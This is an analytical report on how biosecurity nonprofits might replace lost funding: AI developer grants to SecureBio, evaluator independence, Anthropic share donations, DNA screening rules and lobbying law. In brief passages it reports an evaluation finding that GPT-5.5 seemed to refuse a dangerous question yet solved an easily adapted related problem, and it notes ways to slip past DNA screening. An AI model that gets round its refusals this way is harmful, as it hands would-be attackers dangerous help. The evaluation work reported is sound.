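Credits save a nonprofit money only if it would otherwise have paid for the model. If the hypothetical organization spends $200,000 a year on AI models, $1 million in credits would save it that $200,000. After losing its largest donor, it would last six months instead of 5.7. Credits can let a group do work it could not otherwise afford, as NTI intends, but someone still has to pay the staff who use them. The credits probably cost the developer less than their listed price.

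### Does the money soften criticism?

SecureBio's evaluators might go easy on OpenAI to protect the detection team's funding. Kaufman worried about this from the start. He works on SecureBio's detection team, which the grant supports, so he has an interest in concluding that the risk is manageable. His account is still useful because he describes incentives that make SecureBio look less independent.

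His best evidence is the evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The foundation had been considering the grant for months by then, and the AI division's leaders knew that it looked promising but was still undecided. The evaluators still published several concerns. On some tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a solution to a related problem, which a user could easily adapt, so the safeguards gave no real protection in those tests.

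SecureBio risked losing a very large grant by publishing those findings, so their publication is better evidence of independence than a written policy. It is still only one case, and outsiders cannot know whether the report would have been harsher without the pending grant. Kaufman considers the months before the decision the most sensitive time, but the months before a renewal could be worse, because a year into the grant SecureBio could lose staff it had already hired, rather than the expansion it risked losing in April.

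Kaufman thinks evaluation fees create a closer tie than the grant does, because the developer pays the evaluators directly, with no separate division between them. He is right, but the combined payments matter too. OpenAI has paid SecureBio for evaluations and contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which paid for SecureBio's work on agents. Its foundation supports SecureBio's detection team. OpenAI also gives free model access to SecureDNA, a screening project whose charitable funding has gone through SecureBio. Checking each payment separately could miss how much SecureBio has come to depend on one company. Publishing a yearly total for each developer and its foundation would make that dependence easier to judge. The same worry applies to donations from Anthropic employees, since SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too.

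Kaufman does not expect open threats. If anyone used the detection grant to pressure the AI division, he says, he would object publicly and resign if necessary. He worries more that reports will gradually become kinder without anyone asking for it, and he invites readers to point this out if they see it. He also warns that evaluators might become too harsh to prove their independence.

His promise to resign would do little against drift, because there may never be one clear moment to object to. Outside checks would work better. Experts who take no money from developers could repeat some of the tests and compare their conclusions with SecureBio's. Contracts with NIST and the European Commission also help, since those clients have less reason to want a favorable result. But the contracts are too small to replace the developers' fees and grants.

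### Does it let developers relax?

When Kaufman told his colleagues about his first call with OpenAI, they mainly responded that the company might start by not making models that could help someone cause a pandemic. He thought that was largely fair. But other companies were also advancing quickly, so he believed the world would need better defenses even if OpenAI stopped.

His colleagues' reaction points to a harder objection, which is that developers may put less effort into keeping their models from helping to cause an outbreak if they believe someone will catch it early. Kaufman accepts that the effect is real but thinks it is small, because companies would still have their own moral concerns and would still face lawsuits, government orders and damage to their reputations. Detection also covers only one of several routes to large-scale biological harm, and it limits the damage from an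 attack without preventing it. He adds that if better defenses made the world less safe by making companies careless, it would make sense to fund dangerous work to frighten them, which he calls a terrible idea.

That is a good argument for building defenses, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. A detection system funded by Good Ventures would protect people just as well, and OpenAI couldn't take credit for it. But Coefficient Giving was moving away from sequencing, and SecureBio had no other obvious donor ready to pay $17.2 million. If SecureBio had turned the foundation down, detection would probably have been slower for at least another year.

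Kaufman's largest concern is that OpenAI could cite its foundation's grant as proof that the company itself takes the danger seriously, and so face less political pressure to take more demanding steps. OpenAI's public statements make this plausible. Kwon told Reuters that one of the best ways to reduce risk is "more technology". OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues that AI should strengthen society's defenses faster than it raises the risks. OpenAI may sincerely believe this, and it is partly true, but lawmakers who accept the argument might settle for more defensive projects instead of limits on the models.

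Kaufman asks the public to keep pressing all the leading developers to slow down, but considers regulation even more important because no company gains by slowing down alone. Other grantees should insist on being free to speak as openly about their donors. A nonprofit that takes a developer's money for outbreak detection should be able to tell a legislature publicly that detection can't replace safeguards on the developer's models.

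## Donations from people who own shares in AI developers

The OpenAI Foundation makes its decisions through one board, while the thousands of employees, founders and early investors who own shares in AI developers can each decide separately what to fund. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Very little of this wealth is available yet to pay biosecurity researchers. A group that has lost its main funder needs to know how much has only been pledged, how much is held in charitable accounts and how much has reached nonprofits.

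### How shares become grants

An employee's shares usually go through most of these steps before a nonprofit can spend the money, though not always in this order:

- Vesting: employees earn their shares by staying at the company, often for several years. They can't donate shares they haven't earned.
- Early sales: a private company may buy back shares or let investors buy them from staff. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 percent of longer-serving employees' shares, with a limit of $2 million a person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.
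- Public offering: the company lists its shares on an exchange, which gives them a public price and many more possible buyers.
- Lock-up: existing owners agree not to sell for a fixed period after the listing, so that they don't flood the market.
- Transfer to a donor-advised fund: the owner gives shares or cash to a charity that runs accounts for many donors, and can recommend grants from the account later.
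- Grant: the charity checks the recommendation and pays the nonprofit.

Anthropic's lock-up let employees sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and lets them sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. An employee who hears in March that a nonprofit is about to close may therefore be unable to sell shares to help it until May.

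Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, ending by May 17, 2027. Most of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November 2027. If the hypothetical organization with 5.7 months of runway lost its largest donor at the end of November 2026, it would run out of money the same week the 180-day limit expires.

Share prices may also fall when the restrictions end. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists up to 3 billion shares that could become available for sale at once in spring 2027, about three times as many as Anthropic sold in the offering. Many owners will keep their shares, but donors who want to sell will compete with everyone else who has been waiting to.

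### Why money can stay in a donor-advised fund

A gift to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable. The donor normally gets an immediate tax deduction and avoids capital gains tax by giving shares instead of selling them first. The charity that runs the account legally owns the money, although it usually follows the donor's advice about grants.

US law requires private foundations to pay out a minimum share of their assets each year, generally about 5 percent, but does not require this of donor-advised funds. Congress wrote the rule for foundations that a single donor could fund and control. The charities that run donor-advised funds count as public charities, so a gift is legally complete when it reaches them. This makes less sense for an account whose donor still effectively decides when to make grants than for a food bank, which needs its money for this year's work.

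Money can therefore stay in the account for years, first as shares while the donor hopes for a better price, then as cash while the donor decides what to support. Unlike a lock-up, neither delay has an end date that a nonprofit can look up.

Donors can have good reasons to wait, especially if they are new to biosecurity and want to learn about the field first. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier donors because they can already see AI's effects. He may be right, but he also has an interest in promoting Daffy's accounts.

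### What Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the November 23 closing price of $87.64, their combined stakes were worth about $147 billion, and the promised 80 percent was worth about $118 billion.

The value of that promise has grown with the share price, while the promised percentage has stayed the same. When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, it put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which would make their combined pledge about $21 billion. Sataua (2026) calculated that it was worth nearly $80 billion by late October. Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

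Employees' gifts are further along. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation program. The company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees, and one for each share donated by newer staff. Newer staff are those whose job offers are dated May 17, 2024, or later, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

Protos also found evidence of completed gifts in the documents. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and in October Anthropic matched them with about 28 million shares, which it valued at $2 billion. Employees themselves gave about 9 million shares if every donor qualified for the three-for-one match, or about 28 million if every donor got one-for-one, so the gifts and the match together were worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion. Much of that money may still be in donor-advised funds.

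The table shows how much smaller the known sums become as the money gets closer to nonprofits.

| Stage | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paper wealth | All the founders' shares | About $147 billion |
| Pledged | 80 percent of the founders' shares | About $118 billion, revocable |
| Given to charities, including donor-advised funds | Employees' August gifts and the company's match | $2.7 billion to $4 billion at the September valuation |
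| Grants paid from those gifts | Payments to working nonprofits | No public total |

Much larger employee gifts may follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the founders' pledge, the employee matching program and a new company fund together cover roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares. Subtracting the founders' 8 percent (an approximate figure) and the company fund's 5 percent leaves about 7 percent, or roughly $100 billion, for the employee program. Rounding the total by one percentage point would change this estimate by $15 billion.

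The match is expensive for other shareholders, as Weinberg noted in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. They probably could not force Anthropic to end it, because under the share structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic could still offer less generous terms to future staff, as it has already done once.

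The company fund is separate from these personal gifts. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a company that Anthropic owns outright and that holds 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and Anthropic's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Because the fund is not a foundation, it does not have to pay out anything each year or publish a tax return. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities but has not said when the fund will start giving.

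### OpenAI's employees and early investors

Much less is known about gifts from OpenAI's employees, and there appear to be no public totals for what they have pledged or given. Sam Altman has signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, but it is not legally binding either.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had announced it was moving toward a listing, but the company does not appear to have set a date. A company can prepare a listing in private and then decide against it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company that goes ahead must publish its documents at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Nonprofits would so have some warning, although a lock-up could delay large gifts by months.

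Two early investors in Anthropic, Moskovitz and Tuna, already fund biosecurity. They moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Their spokesperson did not name the nonprofit. If it supports Coefficient Giving's grants, part of the field's existing funding depends on Anthropic shares, as the new donors' money does.

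### From $100 million pledged to $5 million granted

Suppose a group of employees pledges shares worth $100 million. They sell half of them after the lock-up, when the price has fallen by 50 percent, and put the proceeds in donor-advised funds. They then grant one fifth of the proceeds each year:

$100 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = $5 million in the first year

At the end of that year, $20 million is still in the accounts and the unsold shares are worth $25 million. The other $50 million was lost when the price fell, although nobody broke a promise.

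Anthropic's shares have risen so quickly that a 50 percent fall would undo only part of one year's growth. Half of the November 23 price is about $44, well above the $25.91 that investors paid in February. The shares also fell 21 percent from their first trade to the close of their third day on the exchange.

The company's match could raise first-year grants to $20 million if every employee in the example qualified for three matching shares and donors handled those shares the same way. Faster giving would help as much as a better price for the shares. If donors granted all their proceeds in the first year, nonprofits would receive $25 million even without a match.

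Only part of this would go to biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the field about 7 percent of its money in 2025. At that share, $5 million in grants would include $350,000 for biosecurity, enough to cover the hypothetical organization's funding gap for one month.

### How closely this resembles FTX

The FTX Future Fund also relied on paper wealth that could lose value quickly. Anthropic's employees can each choose different causes, but their donations all depend on the same share price, so if ten of them fund the same biosecurity group, all ten could cut back at once.

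Some of the new donors also share a social circle. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who have joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least a tenth of their income. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was its 43rd member. Bankman-Fried also joined, but lost his membership after his conviction. People who know one another may favor the same charities and drop them for the same reasons. But the members Takvim counted equal less than 1 percent of Anthropic's staff of 5,300, so most of the new donors may have different interests.

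Nonprofits are already preparing for this money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out what prevents it from growing faster, and raised investment to supply more recipients with mobile phones. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, says he feels "cautious optimism". Preparing is fairly safe for a group that can use what it builds even if the donations don't come. A biosecurity nonprofit that hired ten researchers because it expected gifts from Anthropic staff would be in much the same position as grantees that hired on the Future Fund's promises.

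Anthropic is still a very different company from FTX. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, positive cash flow in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. As a listed company, it must also publish regular financial reports, whereas outsiders had little reliable information about FTX's finances.

Anthropic could still do badly. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the listing, says five customers accounted for a quarter of its revenue. Bad results would probably lower donations over several quarters, giving grantees more time to react than the few days they had in November 2022.

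Completed gifts are also safer than pledges. Employees who have put shares in donor-advised funds cannot take them back, even if they leave Anthropic or stop believing in the cause. A gift from a solvent employee carries little risk of a clawback. The founders' pledge, which is by far the largest sum, has neither protection until they transfer the shares.

A total withdrawal is also less likely when the shares have many separate owners. If half of Anthropic's staff are donors, more than 2,500 people can each decide separately whether to keep giving. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, one of the groups that Good Ventures dropped in 2024. He told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and that he expects midsize donors to matter a great deal.

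### Forecasts for biosecurity

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how much of this money will go to biosecurity. The best-known general estimate is from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who wrote in May 2026 that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The Associated Press called this estimate "napkin math". Intended giving can also take years to become grants.

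If 1 percent of that sum went to biosecurity, the field would receive $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has granted for biosecurity so far in 2026. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 7 percent, it would receive about $2.6 billion, which existing groups could hardly spend well. But if the money the founders pledged moves as slowly as in the $100 million example, first-year grants would total about $5.9 billion. Biosecurity's 1 percent would then be $59 million, probably arriving in 2028.

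These figures differ too much for a board to budget on any of them. Even the lowest would be enough to replace the largest donor at each of fourteen organizations like the hypothetical group. With that money, the field would be well funded in 2028, but some of the groups that lost funding in 2026 would already have closed.

Other causes are also competing for the money. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, expects wild animals to benefit from the listings. Takvim reports that animal welfare is popular among Anthropic's staff. At least one founder plans to donate to a US government program of savings accounts for children, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The best reason to expect donations to biosecurity is that many of these donors work on AI and already worry about its dangers, but they could just as easily give to AI safety research.

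Past giving by technology executives also gives some reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, notes that few of them have given away most of their fortunes, though he thinks the mix of danger and promise around AI should make these donors move quickly.

### Will advice be scarcer than money?

Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not happen automatically. His organization connects donors with scientific projects, so he benefits if donors believe this, but biosecurity grantmaking supports his claim. Coefficient Giving's eleven-person biosecurity team has granted about $14 million per person so far this year. At that rate, granting another $370 million a year would require about 27 more people. They would need to know enough biology to recognize a dangerous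 project, and few people have both that knowledge and grantmaking experience.

Several organizations are trying to supply this advice. Coefficient Giving has expanded its team for outside donors, and Longview now focuses on major donors. Financial advisers are getting involved too. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for employees, lists donations and matching among the questions to consider before selling shares. General wealth advisers can explain the tax benefits of donating, but they probably can't judge biosecurity proposals such as a plan to screen DNA orders.

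Shorb said his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more than those with the few Anthropic employees he has met, who will soon hear from many other people seeking donations. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant quoted in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, warns that charities that first approach donors after a big payday can seem interested only in the money. A biosecurity group should therefore contact advisers well before May 2027, with a short proposal and a list of people who can check its work.

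The shortage of advice could be much less serious than the staffing figures suggest, because donors can share it. If one expert team has investigated a nonprofit, ten donors can use the same report, and an employee who trusts Sentinel Bio can give it money to distribute. For a group with five months of funding left, money is also the more urgent problem, because advising a donor who can't yet sell their shares won't bring in money for next month's salaries.

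Shared advice could also undo some of the benefit of having many donors. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in this new giving. But it has the largest biosecurity team and the closest ties to donors in this circle, so its opinion could influence far more money than its own grants. A group it had turned down would have a better chance with an employee donor who knows the subject, or with an adviser willing to investigate separately.

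## Which AI-biosecurity work each source will pay for

An organization that loses its main funder could approach other funds, governments, AI developers or their shareholders. These sources want to fund different work, so an AI-testing group and a policy group that lost the same donor could have very different chances of replacing the money.

### Four conditions for a true replacement

New money truly replaces a lost grant if it meets four conditions:

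- Same work: it pays for what the old grant paid for, not for a neighboring project that happens to have a sponsor.
- In time: it arrives before the runway ends.
- Lasting: it continues long enough to keep staff. A six-month grant gives a researcher little reason to turn down a permanent job, while a grant of two or three years might.
- Free to publish: the organization can report its findings and criticize the payer without asking permission.

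Money that fails one condition can still help. A small grant that arrives within a month may keep an organization open until a three-year contract begins. A board should therefore check both each source and the whole funding plan against the conditions. But if every new funder wants a new project, even many grants will not keep the existing work going.

### Independent testing of AI models

AI developers are the most likely to pay for testing. They need results before they release a model, they have the money, and only they can give outsiders early access. Freedom to publish is the condition most likely to fail, because the company chooses its tester and can choose another next time. SecureBio did publish critical findings about a model whose evaluation OpenAI had paid for, but it could do this partly because grants, rather than fees, covered most of its costs.

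Some useful research has no obvious funder. Homeland Security Newswire lists an analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study that tested whether AI models help novices. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. Lawmakers need to know both that a model gives would-be attackers poor advice and that it gives poor advice on laboratory work, but its developer might welcome only the first finding.

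Government contracts make testers less dependent on developers, but the European Commission wants to keep some of its tests private. A regulator could instead charge each developer a fee, choose the tester itself and publish what it safely can. Developers would still pay for the testing, but they could no longer favor a lenient tester. The United States would probably need a new law to do this.

### Outbreak detection

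National governments are the most likely to pay for detection in the long term, but the most likely problem is that the funding won't last. SecureBio has $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to make its system faster, but the foundation has not publicly promised to renew the funding. Governments could take over the running costs, but most set their budgets one year at a time.

The problem is worse in poorer countries. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Sentinel*, the $100 million Sentinel outbreak-detection program in West Africa aims to close gaps including a lack of cheap diagnostic tests, surveillance tools and digital infrastructure. A large grant can build those things, but someone must then pay for supplies, repairs and training every year. Al Ozonoff, who works on Sentinel, says in Harvard Global Health Institute's *Q&A with Dr. Al Ozonoff* that the cost of sustaining these systems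 is one of the biggest barriers, because many governments cannot fit it into their budgets.

User fees are unlikely to help much, because an early warning also protects people who don't pay for it. However, a military base or an airport may buy monitoring for itself.

### DNA-order screening and its standards

Companies that make DNA are the most likely to pay for screening in the long term, once a rule requires it. Without a rule, they have a reason to avoid screening, because a competitor that skips it may win their orders. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away.

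This helps explain why some suppliers want regulation. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed a US Senate bill, S. 3741, that would make screening mandatory, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office. New companies are also counting on a mandate. The start-up safely.bio is building software that checks whether a DNA customer is a legitimate researcher. It had raised $57,640 in grants and talked to more than 30 potential customers, but warned that suppliers might not buy the software without regulation, in which case it could run out of money.

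The United States now has a partial mandate for DNA screening. The White House issued the policy on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and use NIST-verified software to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

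Suppliers that want these customers will have to pay for screening, but the policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a later president could change it. NTI wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and cover every supplier. It suggests giving the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so they might not appear until 2028 even if Congress acted in early 2027. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes a European Union proposal with its own screening and reporting duties, which may add to the demand.

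### Will suppliers' money reach the nonprofits?

The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, the standards group at IBBIS, shows why timing is the condition most likely to fail. Its money runs out nine months before the US policy takes full effect. According to IBBIS's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, its standards may not be ready until late 2027 if it raises less than the $539,800 it wants for that year. That could be too late for the October deadline.

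The consortium's membership fees are already a kind of user fee, averaging roughly $3,000 a year per organization. Thirty members would each have to pay about $18,000 to supply the full $539,800. That would be a large increase, but the cost would be small if every supplier in the industry shared it. For example, if suppliers filled a million orders a year (an illustrative figure), a charge of 54 cents per order would cover the full amount.

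Until then, philanthropy is paying much of the cost. IBBIS's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU* describes a July 2025 grant from Sentinel Bio that included $36,000 up front and up to $175,000 to match industry contributions. IBBIS had claimed more than 80 percent of the match, or over $140,000. Apart from small overhead amounts, none of its recent Sentinel Bio money pays for its free screening software.

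A mandate might not solve that last problem. Suppliers could comply by using free tools from IBBIS or SecureDNA, which would give those groups more users to support but no more income. Screening software also needs constant updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that researchers showed in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies released fixes before the researchers' paper appeared, but future fixes will also need funding.

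Suppliers may also pay only for what the rule requires. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*). SecureDNA's system can screen pieces as short as 30 nucleotides, but the policy gives suppliers no reason to pay for that. The consortium wants to develop tests for this kind of evasion, but it says that raising only $305,500 would slow its work on evasion that uses AI. Research beyond today's rules may therefore still need donors.

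Government may not fill the gap either. The policy makes NIST responsible for writing standards, maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and testing suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding". 王方 also quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who doubts that NIST can count on the money for so much work in so little time.

Finally, companies that pay for standards have an interest in making them easy to meet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the main policy risks. The consortium's more than 40 expert advisers, who pay no membership fees, provide some protection. Outside checks also help. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project, supported by Sentinel Bio, to test how suppliers respond to different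 customers and sequences. Donors should keep paying for such tests even if suppliers take over the cost of routine screening.

### Policy research and advocacy

Private donors who give general support are the most likely to pay for policy work. Good Ventures lists the $5.1 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as general support. That is about nine times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the think tank in 2025, though the $5.1 million may cover several years.

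The condition most likely to fail is that the new money pays for the same work, because many sources will fund research but not lobbying. Under US tax law, a charity is generally lobbying when it tells legislators its view of a particular bill or urges the public to contact them about it. A full and fair analysis usually doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion, and neither does advice to an agency writing a rule.

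Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, recommends using federal purchasing rules to spread DNA screening. A foundation can safely pay for research like that, but asking a senator to vote for S. 3741 is lobbying. Some groups take sides openly. Rocco reports in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* that Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill.

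### What US law lets each donor fund

Nonprofits cannot spend federal awards on lobbying, but they can still lobby with other money if they keep the costs separate. A nonprofit that replaced all its private general support with federal awards could keep its researchers but have no money for meetings with legislators about a bill.

A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying. If it does, it owes a tax of 20 percent of the money, and a further 100 percent if it fails to correct the violation. But it may give general support to a US public charity that lobbies, as long as the two have no agreement, written or spoken, to use the money for lobbying. It may also fund a project that includes lobbying, up to the cost of the project's other work. If a $500,000 project includes $50,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give $450,000 and another donor must supply the rest.

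US public charities, which include most nonprofits in this field, may do a limited amount of lobbying. Many can choose a test based on spending. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. If all of the hypothetical organization's $6 million budget counted, its limit would be:

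$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $225,000 = $450,000

It could spend up to a quarter of that, $112,500, on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that doesn't choose this test must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of its activities, a much vaguer limit. The limits apply to a whole legal entity, so a university center shares them with the rest of its university.

For most policy groups, $450,000 would pay for two or three full-time lobbyists, so the legal limit is less of a problem than finding a donor whose money they can spend on lobbying. The new wealth from AI shares may help less than its size suggests, because much of it will pass through donor-advised funds. The charities that host these funds usually refuse to earmark grants for lobbying, though they can give general support to charities that do some lobbying. Donors can also support a social welfare organization,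 a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby without a fixed limit, but they get no charitable tax deduction.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is British, so the US limits on charities don't apply to it directly, but they still restrict what an American foundation can fund there.

### Fellowships that train people

Fellowships are the easiest of the five to replace because each program costs little. Good Ventures lists $86,981 for the Johns Hopkins center's Health Security Scholars in 2024, $286,000 for a policy fellowship at the University of Maryland in 2023, and $250,000 for conference fellowships at the Science History Institute in 2024. The three grants total less than 4 percent of SecureBio's detection grant.

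Small and midsize donors, including AI employees who are new to giving, are the most likely to pay for fellowships. A fellowship has a clear price, and a donor needs to know less biology to judge one than to judge a laboratory project. The most likely problem is that the funding will not last, because a donor can pay for one class and then lose interest. Even a steady program does limited good if its graduates cannot find jobs, and some of those jobs would disappear if a major funder left. Employers could pay part of the cost, but small nonprofits that had just lost funding would probably stop hiring first.

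### The five kinds of work compared

| Work | Likeliest payer | Condition most likely to fail | Example | Could fees or a mandate help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | AI developers | Free to publish | SecureBio's AI division | Yes, if a regulator chose the testers |
| Outbreak detection | National governments | Lasting | SecureBio's detection team | Only at sites that buy their own monitoring |
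| DNA screening and standards | DNA suppliers, once a rule requires it | In time | IBBIS | Yes, but perhaps not for research beyond the rules |
| Policy research and advocacy | Private donors of general support | Same work | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | No |
| Fellowships | Small and midsize donors | Lasting | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | A little, through employers |

### Advocacy has the weakest fallback

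Policy advocacy would be the hardest of the five to keep funded on acceptable terms. Developers and governments both need tests of AI models, and suppliers will soon have to screen many of their orders. Detection has attracted the largest known grant from a developer's foundation, and one donor could afford to save a fellowship. Advocacy depends almost entirely on flexible private money, the kind lost when a funder leaves. AI developers can pay for policy work, but a group that campaigns for limits on their models could hardly rely on their money.

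The best argument for ranking outbreak detection last instead is its cost. A few wealthy donors could fund a policy group for years, but a national detection system would cost far more than SecureBio's $17.2 million. If governments refused to pay for one, few private donors could, and the laboratories would close even if people were free to criticize the decision. A donor worried about leaving the largest funding gap should therefore be most concerned about detection.

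Advocacy is still more exposed than laboratory work because even a willing government cannot take over lobbying, while it can fund a laboratory if legislators agree. Persuading legislators may take the same advocacy that has lost its donor. The ranking is less convincing for groups that campaign only for DNA screening, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic support mandatory screening and people with AI fortunes have little to lose from it. Groups that want strict limits on AI models have fewer potential funders, because many of the donors who care most about AI risk own shares that such limits could make less valuable.
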